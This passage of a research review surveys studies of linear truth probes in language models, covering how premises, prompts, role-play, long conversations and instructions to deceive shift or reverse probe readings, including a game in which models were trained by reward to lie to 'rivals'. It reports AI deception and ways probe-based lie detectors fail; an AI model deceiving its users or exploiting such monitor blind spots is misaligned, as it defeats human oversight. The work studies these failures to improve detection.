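CCS often failed to converge to a good solution with these data, so the researchers added a more stable variant, contrast-consistent reflection, which looks for the plane in which the activations of a statement and its negation are mirror images. This variant made similar errors. In OLMo's later layers, instruction tuning increased E4 relative to E3, which suggests that the tuned model was more likely to treat earlier assertions as true.

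Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to language models, even though an intervention on the premises suggested that the truth directions play a causal role in inference. But the probes may not be at fault, because the model's own output was about as sensitive to irrelevant text as the probes trained without premises. If random letters really do change the model's judgement, a probe whose output changes with them is faithfully reflecting an incoherent judgement.

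Letting earlier text influence its representation of truth can also help a network predict what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Separating true from false helped the model predict the text, and it developed a linear encoding of truth. In such data, even an unrelated falsehood is evidence that the next statement will be false too. This could explain some of E2, but is unlikely to explain the effect of random letters.

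### How far context turns the vector

The error scores describe how a statement moves along a fixed direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how the direction itself changes. They asked a model to support or refute each statement, with and without a relevant passage, and recorded the activation just before it began its answer. A statement's truth vector is the activation before the true answer minus the activation before the false one. If v_c is this vector with context and v_n the vector without it, the two measures are

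θ = arccos(cosine similarity of v_c and v_n)  and  r = ‖v_c‖ / ‖v_n‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. An angle of 0 degrees means that context has left the direction unchanged, and a ratio above 1 means that it has pushed true and false further apart.

In all four models, the angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and then fell sharply, but never reached 0. The fall began around layer 9 and ended near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it began around layers 14 to 16 and ended between layers 20 and 25. The angle mostly stayed flat in later layers, but in every model except SmolLM3-3B it rose again for political fact-checks and for passages that contradicted what a model would have learned in training.

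The ratio r usually peaked above 1 in the middle layers. By the final layer the effect was smaller and less regular:

| Statements and context | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical fact-checks | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Political fact-checks | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Scientific fact-checks | 1.10 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Film synopses | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
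| Lobbying, with text of bills | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Lobbying, with company descriptions | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Passages against learned knowledge | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| Passages in line with learned knowledge | 1.34 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.16 |

Context lengthened the vector in 22 of the 32 combinations, but often by only a few percent.

Adarsh and colleagues tested how much of this depends on the passage's content by replacing the passage with random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs or passages that belonged to other statements. In Llama's final layer, passages that contradicted learned knowledge turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than these replacements did. For political fact-checks, the difference was 12 to 14 degrees in Llama and 18 to 21 in Mistral. In many other cases, irrelevant text turned the vector at least as far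 as relevant text. For film synopses in Qwen, irrelevant text turned it 2 to 12 degrees further.

The researchers suggest that relevance is reflected in the angle in larger models and in the length in smaller ones. This pattern is tentative because it rests on two models of each size, from four families.

The design also mixes truth with the instruction to support or refute a statement. For a true statement, the true answer is always the one that supports it, so the vector includes the difference between being told to support and being told to refute. Because the researchers computed an angle for each statement before averaging, that difference doesn't cancel out, and some of the rotation may reflect how the model encodes the instruction. The researchers describe the analysis as correlational, and neither measure consistently tracked changes in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

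### Instructions and harder statements

The form of a prompt can change the truth direction even when it adds no new information. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions found in the two settings were almost at right angles, and at some layers a probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy on the prompted ones. Differently worded requests to judge correctness produced closely aligned directions.

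In the control prompts, removing the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements, even though the question was still there, so the question alone doesn't explain the change. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference. The direction also turned, though less, when meaningless words or "Read the following sentence" came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it. The probe may be reading the model's upcoming answer after "Answer:", and something closer to recognition of a fact after a bare statement.

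The request to judge correctness did make the truth code more uniform across some tasks. Besides F0 and F1, Poulis and colleagues used these:

- F2 joins two facts about cities with "and".
- F3, F4 and F5 say how many cities in a list are in a given country, with two, five and six cities. F5 asks about two countries at once.
- A1, A2 and A3 are equations with one, two and three arithmetic operations.

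On bare statements, a probe trained on A1 reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual tasks F0 to F2 at layer 25, but one trained on A2 transferred only weakly. When the prompt included a request to judge correctness, the averages were 1.0 for the A1 probe and 0.96 for the A2 probe. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mostly in probes trained on the counting tasks, so the improvement depends on the model family.

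No prompt made the probes reliable on the harder tasks. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 scored 0.82, so there was a linear code for correct counts that the F3 probe did not capture. Performance dropped once the list had three cities. With two, a model can check each city separately without counting. Harder statements are also longer, and the probes used only the final token, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

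### What remains of universality

For simple facts in the middle and later layers, one direction can separate true from false statements across negation and conjunction. But these results contradict the stronger claim that a direction found in one setting works in all of them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that both sides of the earlier dispute were partly right. In their view, a network contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one, and a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them.

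Probes trained in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics each transferred well to the other four domains. On answers that the model had changed to agree with a user, their AUROC was only about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a common direction can exist even when transfer fails. After the general directions were removed from the activations, newly trained probes still worked in their own domain but fell to near chance in the others, which is direct evidence that some truth directions are domain-specific.

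Their results also call for caution about the near-right angles reported in other work. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that weights dimensions by how much the test activations vary along them accounted for 98 percent. This weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and we would expect a probe to work on a dataset when its scores agree with those of a probe trained there. Still, the comparison shows that two directions can look almost unrelated and rank statements in much the same way, so transfer tests like those of Poulis and colleagues are better evidence of a changed code than angles are.

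A general direction found by joint training is general only across the domains it was trained on. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as diverse as possible, but warn that the probe may still miss new kinds of deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many existing probes failed when models role-played characters with false beliefs.

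## Truth readings during conversation and role-play

In the experiments described so far, the added context was a premise, a passage or an instruction. A conversation can also assign a model a role, such as a spiritual teacher or a naturalist of the 1880s, which may require it to make claims it would otherwise reject. A truth probe's score could then reflect either the character's views or the facts. Studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to disagree about which.

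### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model tuned for conversation. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. "Yes" and "no" were therefore correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word "yes". Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have answers that no conversation should change. Conversation-relevant questions concern the topic under discussion, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

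The researchers gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at that answer token. They therefore had a score for the answer the model would have rejected as well as for the one it would have given. They trained a logistic probe on 90 percent of the generic questions and summarised its scores on other questions as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

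Here φ is the probe's score before the logistic formula turns it into a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and the sum runs over all questions in a set. The scores in this example are invented:

| Question | Context | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the heart pump blood? | None | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Can a crystal cure an infection? | None | 1 | −1 | 2 |
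| Does the heart pump blood? | Conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Can a crystal cure an infection? | Conversation | −3 | 2 | −5 |

The margin falls from 7 to −3, although the probe still ranks the answers about the heart correctly. A negative margin therefore doesn't mean that the ranking has reversed for every question. Like AUROC, the margin also stays the same when every answer's score changes by the same amount.

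### Opposite day

The first test was a game in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the scripted reply, the model denies that it is opposite day and refuses, which means it agrees under the rules of the game. Two examples follow, and in one the model confirms that the Earth is larger than the sun.

A probe trained only on questions without earlier text was much worse at separating factual from non-factual answers after the announcement. After the examples, it ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed its ranking. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first probe had learned which answer the model treats as appropriate. Training normally rewards factual answers, so the appropriate answer is also the factual one, except in situations like the game.

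The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and kept the factual labels, although which label is right in that context is debatable. A probe trained on these data has to rely on something that stays the same when the required answer flips. They used this more robust probe for the longer conversations, but the original probe gave similar results there.

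### What changed during longer conversations

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, from earlier published research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, which a language model wrote, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and finally calls itself a god.

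In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic under discussion. This reversal appeared at about layers 24 to 26, where factuality first became readable, and continued through the later layers. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions inside these conversations, which makes the stability of those questions slightly less impressive but can't explain the reversal.

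The researchers also measured how often the model itself chose the factual answer. These percentages describe its answers and do not depend on the probe:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
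| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

Guessing would give about 50 percent on these balanced questions, so an accuracy of 0 percent, like an AUROC of 0, means the model's answers were reversed. The negative margin means something similar for the activations. On consciousness, the model's answers were closer to guessing, even though the margin clearly reversed. The "factual" answers to those questions are also more debatable, which is one reason the researchers added the chakra conversation.

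One measure can also change without the other. Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions rose sharply but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, while the model's accuracy on them remained at 94.8 percent.

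Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

- When Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness, the margin reversed much as it had with the replayed text.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. The margin switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was.
- After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.
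- The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The smaller model may simply follow long contexts less well.
- Qwen3 14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the reversal on opposite day. The longer conversations were no use as a test, because it answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly even without context.

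Probes trained without labels, using contrast-consistent search, were no more robust. Of 100 such probes, 70 were at least 90 percent accurate on generic questions without context. After a conversation, many of these 70 did worse than chance on the topic questions, and often on generic ones too.

Probes can keep working as a conversation gets longer. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models instructed to be high or low in each. From the second to the tenth turn, the probes separated high from low in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the separation was statistically significant in 31. But the instruction determines the correct score in that test, whereas the role and the facts require different scores in the chakra conversation.

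Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. Asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. Readings at the answer token also come too late to show what caused the answer.

### Instructions to deceive

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used a single instruction instead of a conversation. They asked models to judge factual statements as "True" or "False" under a truthful, neutral or deceptive prompt. The deceptive prompt told the model that it was a dishonest assistant and should judge each statement incorrectly.

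On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97 percent under the neutral prompt to 10 percent under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 98 to 16 percent. Other models were less compliant. Llama-3.1-70B still answered correctly 60 percent of the time, and Mistral-7B 92 percent.

The researchers then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the instructed answer from the last activation before the model replied. In Llama, the probe at the best layer was 84 percent accurate under the truthful prompt, 86 percent under the neutral one and 80 percent under the deceptive one. These figures are for a probe that allows for negation, as *Truth is Universal* recommends.

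Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the three prompts. Their method therefore doesn't support their inference that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three, and that the factual signal is thus preserved. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the factual one. If weights w and offset b predict the facts, then −w and −b predict their opposites equally well. The probes could therefore be highly accurate under every prompt whether the truth code stayed the same or reversed. Training a probe under the truthful prompt and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one could distinguish these cases.

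Long and colleagues also compared the average strengths of sparse autoencoder features under the different prompts. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 throughout. But each average covers both true and false statements, so the difference between true and false largely cancels out. The remaining difference between prompts may encode the instruction itself. The features that "flip" in this study are active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other, which isn't the same as a truth direction changing sign.

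In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, several of the same researchers (Fu, Long and Li, 2025) studied models whose weights had been rounded to save memory. They concluded that these models "know" the truth internally when they answer falsely under deceptive prompts. That conclusion also needs to be tested with the same probe across prompts.

### Characters with outdated beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied characters who would sincerely assert falsehoods. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, they generated 120 era-believed statements, which are false but which the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They compared these with 120 era-false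 statements on similar topics, which are also false but which the character would have rejected.

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers sometimes created a character with a system prompt, a standing instruction that described the person's identity, era, style and knowledge. They also created characters by giving the model up to 32 first-person questions and answers about the person's life, without a name. They then placed each test statement in a user's message and recorded the activation at its last token.

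They trained the probe on plain true and false statements from the dataset that Marks and Tegmark had used, and put its scores on a calibrated scale:

z = (s − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Here s is the raw score, m₀ is the average score for false statements and m₁ is the average for true ones. An average false statement has a calibrated value of 0, and an average true one has a value of 1. If m₀ is −2 and m₁ is 3, a statement that scores −1 has a calibrated value of 0.2.

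The model identified itself as the character in every test with the system prompt, but about half the time with 32 biographical examples, so a weak effect of examples may partly reflect incomplete role-play. Neither method moved the scores of era-believed statements into the true range, and these scores stayed close to the scores of era-false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts and examples change what the model says but do little to change what it represents as true.

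They did find some selective protection of the character's beliefs, which they measured as

gap = (change for era-believed statements) − (change for era-false statements)

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.46 with 32 examples, and it was positive for all 15 characters under both methods. These figures appear to be in the probe's raw units, so a gap of 0.86 doesn't mean a movement of 86 percent towards the true range. The gap can be positive even when statements the character would believe score as less true than before. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the average score of era-believed statements by 0.91 and that of era-false statements by 1.88.

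The results at layer 30 deserve less weight than those at layer 56. When the researchers tested a probe trained on plain text on statements in chat format, it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. Their control experiments in Llama seem to use layer 30. In those experiments, biographical facts about the right character gave a gap of 0.88, facts about other characters gave 0.67, and neutral facts gave about 0.35. Taken at face value, these gaps imply that much of the protection had little to do with the particular character.

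The measurement is cleaner for Qwen 3 8B because the probe kept an AUROC of 0.99 in chat format at the chosen layer. On the calibrated scale, the gap was only 0.033 with either the system prompt or the examples. With the system prompt, it was positive for nine of the 15 characters, hardly more than chance.

Fine-tuning Llama on a character's answers raised the calibrated score of era-believed statements by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. The starting score was presumably this high because many outdated theories still sound plausible. A more elaborate form of character training raised the score by 0.12. The largest rise, 0.28, was for falsehoods about historical atrocities in a model trained on bad medical advice. This model had emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples.

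### Whether the results conflict

The studies differ in so many respects that the headline findings can't be compared directly.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Long and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token read | The model's "Yes" or "No" | Last token before the answer | Last token of a user's statement |
| Form | Question with a supplied answer | Request to judge a statement | Bare statement |
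| Topic | Subject of the conversation, general facts | General facts | Beliefs of the character's era |
| Role | Established over several turns | One instruction to deceive | Description or biography |
| Probe training | Questions without context and on opposite day | Separate probe for each instruction | Plain statements |

Long and colleagues' probes would succeed whether or not the truth code had reversed, so their success doesn't contradict either of the other studies. The results for ordinary facts also agree, since a conversation about chakras barely changed the scores for basic science and playing Darwin did not give Llama a wholly different set of truths.

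The results are in tension over claims that belong to the role. Truth readings reversed for questions about chakras but hardly changed for statements believed in the character's era. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they put the statements in the model's own turn. This weakens the obvious explanation based on token position, that a sentence in a user's message isn't something the character has said.

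Ying and colleagues found a much larger effect in the same Llama model when they read the model's own turn. They placed true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Probes trained on ordinary truth then had an AUROC of only about 0.55. The larger effect may reflect the kind of role as much as the token position, because a dishonest character knows its statements are false, while Darwin would have been sincere about the aether.

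They counted true statements as lies in this setting, because the user expects falsehoods. A probe trained with those labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts, or 0.72 with the labels reversed, so the model's encoding of literal truth seems to have partly persisted in the dishonest role. Their jointly trained probe also worked in this setting.

The content of the context probably matters more. In the chakra conversation, the model has already repeatedly made unusual claims about chakras. The biographical examples for Darwin contain facts about a life and needn't mention the aether. The sun story has strange content but doesn't present it as the model's own view, and it had little effect. These results suggest that a topic's scores reverse when the model appears to have committed itself to claims about that topic, although no experiment here varied this factor alone.

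Probe training may also contribute. Opposite day separates the factual answer from the required answer, but not from what the speaker appears to think, because someone playing the game still knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun. A probe that tracked the speaker's apparent view would therefore fit both parts of Lampinen and colleagues' training data, and its readings would reverse once the speaker came to believe in chakras.

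Sturgeon and colleagues have weak evidence that models represent such views separately from truth. A probe trained to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements was 95.2 percent accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with that of the truth probe. However, the two groups of statements may differ in style as well as in whether the character would accept them. Still, a network that represents a character's opinions separately could keep its representation of truth unchanged while playing that character.

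### A role or a belief

Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe their results as role-play. On this reading, the activations at the answer token reflect what the current character would consider true, and the model's general knowledge is unchanged. Alternatively, the conversation may change what the model itself treats as true, at least until the conversation ends. The model would then rely on the new claim no matter who was speaking, including in tasks unrelated to the character.

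The argument between two copies of a model is the best evidence for role-play. It would be odd for a model to change its mind about consciousness at every turn, but a model that keeps track of two speakers has to switch between their views. The weak effect of stories also fits role-play, although a model could reasonably treat explicit fiction as poor evidence about the world. The similar effects of replayed and self-written conversations are less informative, because a text can assign a role or provide evidence regardless of who wrote it.

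The correction at the end of the chakra conversation is also ambiguous, because self-criticism gives the model both a new role and a reason to revise a belief. The margin stayed negative afterwards, so either some of the earlier role persisted or the model only partly revised the belief.

Challenging a model's claim is informative because the model has to do something with the claim. Sturgeon and colleagues had the model assert a statement that people believed in the character's era, then told it that many experts disagreed. Llama fine-tuned on a character's answers defended the statement only 14 percent of the time, often retracting it while staying in character, and the prompted versions defended theirs even less often. When the statement was true and the character would also have accepted it, the fine-tuned model defended it against the same challenge 65 percent of the time. This favours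 the role-play explanation for these characters, but there is no equivalent test for the chakra conversation.

Other measures of belief don't settle the question either, because they can move in opposite directions. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers tried to persuade Qwen2.5-7B to change its answers to trivia questions. On questions it answered wrongly both before and after, the probability it assigned to its answer being true fell by 0.17, while a probe's score rose by 0.27.

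Changing the role while keeping the claim fixed is a more direct test. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain falsehood. The model acted as if it believed the falsehood when its system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. Testing it only with the Qwen3 prompt would have made this look like an ordinary false belief.

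The same approach could decide between the interpretations of the chakra result. At the end of the conversation, researchers would present the same claims about chakras as the character's answer, as a remark by the user and as a line in an encyclopaedia. They would score all three with one probe trained across several speakers and roles. They would also give the model a task outside the role, such as advising a patient, that depends on whether the claims are true, without hinting that anything earlier was wrong.

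If only the character's answers reverse and the advice is sound, the role-play interpretation is right. If the scores reverse for every speaker and the advice relies on chakras, the conversation has changed what the model treats as true. Repeating the test after Darwin has spent several turns defending the aether would show whether the two studies conflict.

Part of the difficulty would remain, because a request for neutral advice also assigns a role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the directions for traits such as assertiveness differ between personas, including the standard assistant. The test can show whether a claim carries over from the character to the assistant, but it can't measure the model's view outside any role.

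## Choosing the contexts on which a probe is trained

Many of the failures in the last two sections could have occurred because the training labels fit two concepts equally well, such as truth and the answer that the model should give. Sturgeon and colleagues also worry that their own truth probe might track how coherent or likely a statement is. Researchers have tried to fix this problem by choosing training contexts in which the labels fit only one concept, or by limiting the directions a probe may use.

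### When two concepts share their labels

Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 or −1 in the same way for the answer that the situation prescribes. Suppose one probe computes the score 0.3t + 0.7a and another computes 0.7t + 0.3a:

| Truth (t) | Prescribed answer (a) | 0.3t + 0.7a | 0.7t + 0.3a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
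| −1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

If the model should always answer honestly in the training contexts, only the top two rows occur, so both probes give identical scores and have an AUROC of 1. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between two candidate labels perfect aliasing. Neither more training data nor a held-out test from the same contexts would help to tell the probes apart. In a context that calls for false answers, only the bottom two rows occur. The first probe then ranks false above true and has an AUROC of 0, while the second still has an AUROC of 1.

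Training still produces one particular mixture, even though the labels don't favour any. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain what determines which one in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Linear probes are usually trained with a penalty on the squared length of w. This favours directions along which activations vary widely, because a small weight there changes the score a lot.

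Suppose truth moves one number in the activation by ±1 and the prescribed answer moves another by ±1.53. The shortest w that scores every true training case at 1 or more, and every false one at −1 or less, is about (0.30, 0.46). Since 0.46 × 1.53 is about 0.7, the score is about 0.3t + 0.7a, which is the score that reverses. If the two effect sizes were swapped, so that truth had the larger effect, training would give about 0.7t + 0.3a.

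Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the activations before training, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. This requires no extra labels and no guess about which attribute might mislead the probe. In a simulation, they made a misleading attribute vary five times as widely as the right feature and agree with the label in 90 percent of 1,000 training examples, but in only half of the test examples. A probe trained on whitened activations was almost perfect when the data had fewer noise dimensions than examples, and it still did much better than an ordinary probe when there were more.

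Whitening depends on the 10 percent of training examples in which the right feature and the misleading one disagree. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that a whitened probe approaches when the data have many noise dimensions. With the simulation's settings, the right feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the misleading one 0.02. As agreement in training approaches 100 percent, both contributions approach about 0.5, so they cancel whenever the features disagree and the score is 0. Whitening would therefore at best turn a reversed probe into one that guesses under perfect aliasing.

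### The ally and rival game

Jayabahu built a game in which the experimenter controls when the truth and the prescribed answer agree. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a code such as "L if the value is 0, or K if the value is 1", with new letters on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

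Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning that rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others were only instructed to deceive rivals. The probes used the last activation before the answer. One kind was trained on about 350 ally trials, where the truth and the prescribed answer always agree, and the other on 700 trials with allies and rivals. The table shows their AUROC for the true bit at the final layer, on about 150 new rival trials per run.

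| Model | Source of the behaviour | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Mixed-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three runs) | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
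| Mistral-7B | Rewards, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 might suggest that the model has stopped representing the truth, but the same number describes an excellent probe for the prescribed answer. The AUROC for truth is the share of pairs in which a rival trial with bit 1 scores higher than one with bit 0. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the bit, so its AUROC uses the same pairs but requires the other trial to score higher. A pair in the right order for truth is in the wrong order for the prescribed answer, and a tie counts as half for each. Therefore

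AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

The two labels are identical on ally trials, so for any model, training a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe on those trials gives the same probe. Its AUROC is 0.006 when scored against one label and 0.994 when scored against the other.

The mixed-trained probe differs from the ally-trained probe by more than a flipped sign. It is trained to rank the bit correctly for both allies and rivals. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role can do that, because the role reverses the relation between the answer and the bit. The activations must therefore contain further information about the bit. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions at the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-trained probe's AUROC on new ally trials.

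Perfect aliasing makes a reversal possible but not inevitable, as the last two rows show. The models in those rows gave every rival the same value regardless of the bit, so about half of those answers were false by coincidence. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the bit, but the ally-trained probe kept ranking the bit correctly.

The results also depend on the probe's layer. In one Gemma run, the ally-trained probe's AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. In the other two runs, it ranked the bit correctly up to layer 16. The mixed-trained probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. Perhaps the model's upcoming answer takes up more of the activation near the output, which would push the probe's mixture towards the version that reverses.

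Jayabahu compares mixed training to the use of negated statements in *Truth is Universal*. The opposite-day examples of Lampinen and colleagues have a similar purpose.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Perfect aliasing also affects comparisons between prompts. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B instructions about rivals in 15 wordings, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to lie on every rival request. Jayabahu trained a refitted probe for each wording on that wording's ally trials. Jayabahu also trained a frozen probe once, on the ally trials of a reference wording, and used it to score the other 14 wordings.

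On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' scores alone would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's code for truth. The gap was largest for the strictest demand, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified new ally trials of that wording perfectly, so an ordinary validation test would have accepted either.

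The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread. With two of the wordings, the model gave rivals false answers at almost the same rate, 80.3 and 80.5 percent, yet the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Among all pairs of wordings with similar rates, the AUROCs of refitted probes differed by a median of 0.335 and those of frozen probes by 0.025. In the earlier example, a slight change in the activations can shift the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7 without affecting ally trials.

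A frozen probe can miss a readable code that a refitted probe finds. Jayabahu also wrote prompts in which the model has to work out the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. A mixed-trained probe from the original game, applied unchanged to this task in the reward-trained Gemma, fell to an AUROC of 0.282. Probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. But a researcher with only the refitted results from the 15 instructions would have inferred reversals that a single fixed direction does not show. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results.

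### Stated facts and inferred facts

The fall to 0.282 points to a weakness in the main result. The system prompt states the bit, so the mixed-trained probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model concluded. The queue task partly addresses this concern. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed-trained probe was at chance until layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. A probe trained on two of the task's four templates also worked on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28. But the models did not lie reliably on this task, so it doesn't reproduce the clean contrast of the original game.

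The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 is also flawed because the mixed-trained probe had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers. The extra examples could hardly explain a complete reversal, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain they produced.

A probe's ability to recover the bit also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe recovers. Jayabahu added the mixed-trained direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations, at strengths up to 1.35 times the activations' typical length, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In the instructed Gemma, the ally-trained direction changed answers more than the mixed-trained direction did, although it was a worse measure of truth.

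Finally, mixed training requires labelled examples of situations in which the two concepts disagree. These are easy to produce for an invented game, but researchers studying a deployed model may not know which situations those are.

### How many kinds of context a probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that the benefit of diverse training data depends on the concept, although the usual advice is to make the data as diverse as possible. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Language models wrote up to 590 training conversations per probe.

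Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction-following, one kind checked whether the model refused without good reason, and another checked whether it contradicted a document it had received. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, first with generated conversations and then with real ones. The last column gives the share of the improvement from a full training set that remained after the tested kind was removed from it.

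| Concept | Transfer AUROC, generated | Transfer AUROC, real | Gain without the tested kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Instruction followed | 0.80 | 0.59 | About two thirds |

Within a single kind of example, the concepts were about equally easy to learn, since a probe for any of them made half of its eventual gain after 7 to 11 generated examples of the right kind. The concepts differed in how well one kind of example substituted for another. A probe for high-stakes situations could be trained on almost any conversations, but a probe for instruction-following needed examples of each way an instruction can fail.

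Researchers can run this transfer test before deployment, using only a generated set of contexts sorted into kinds. The test shows whether a probe trained on some of these kinds works on the others, but it can't reveal a kind that nobody listed.

### Training on several styles

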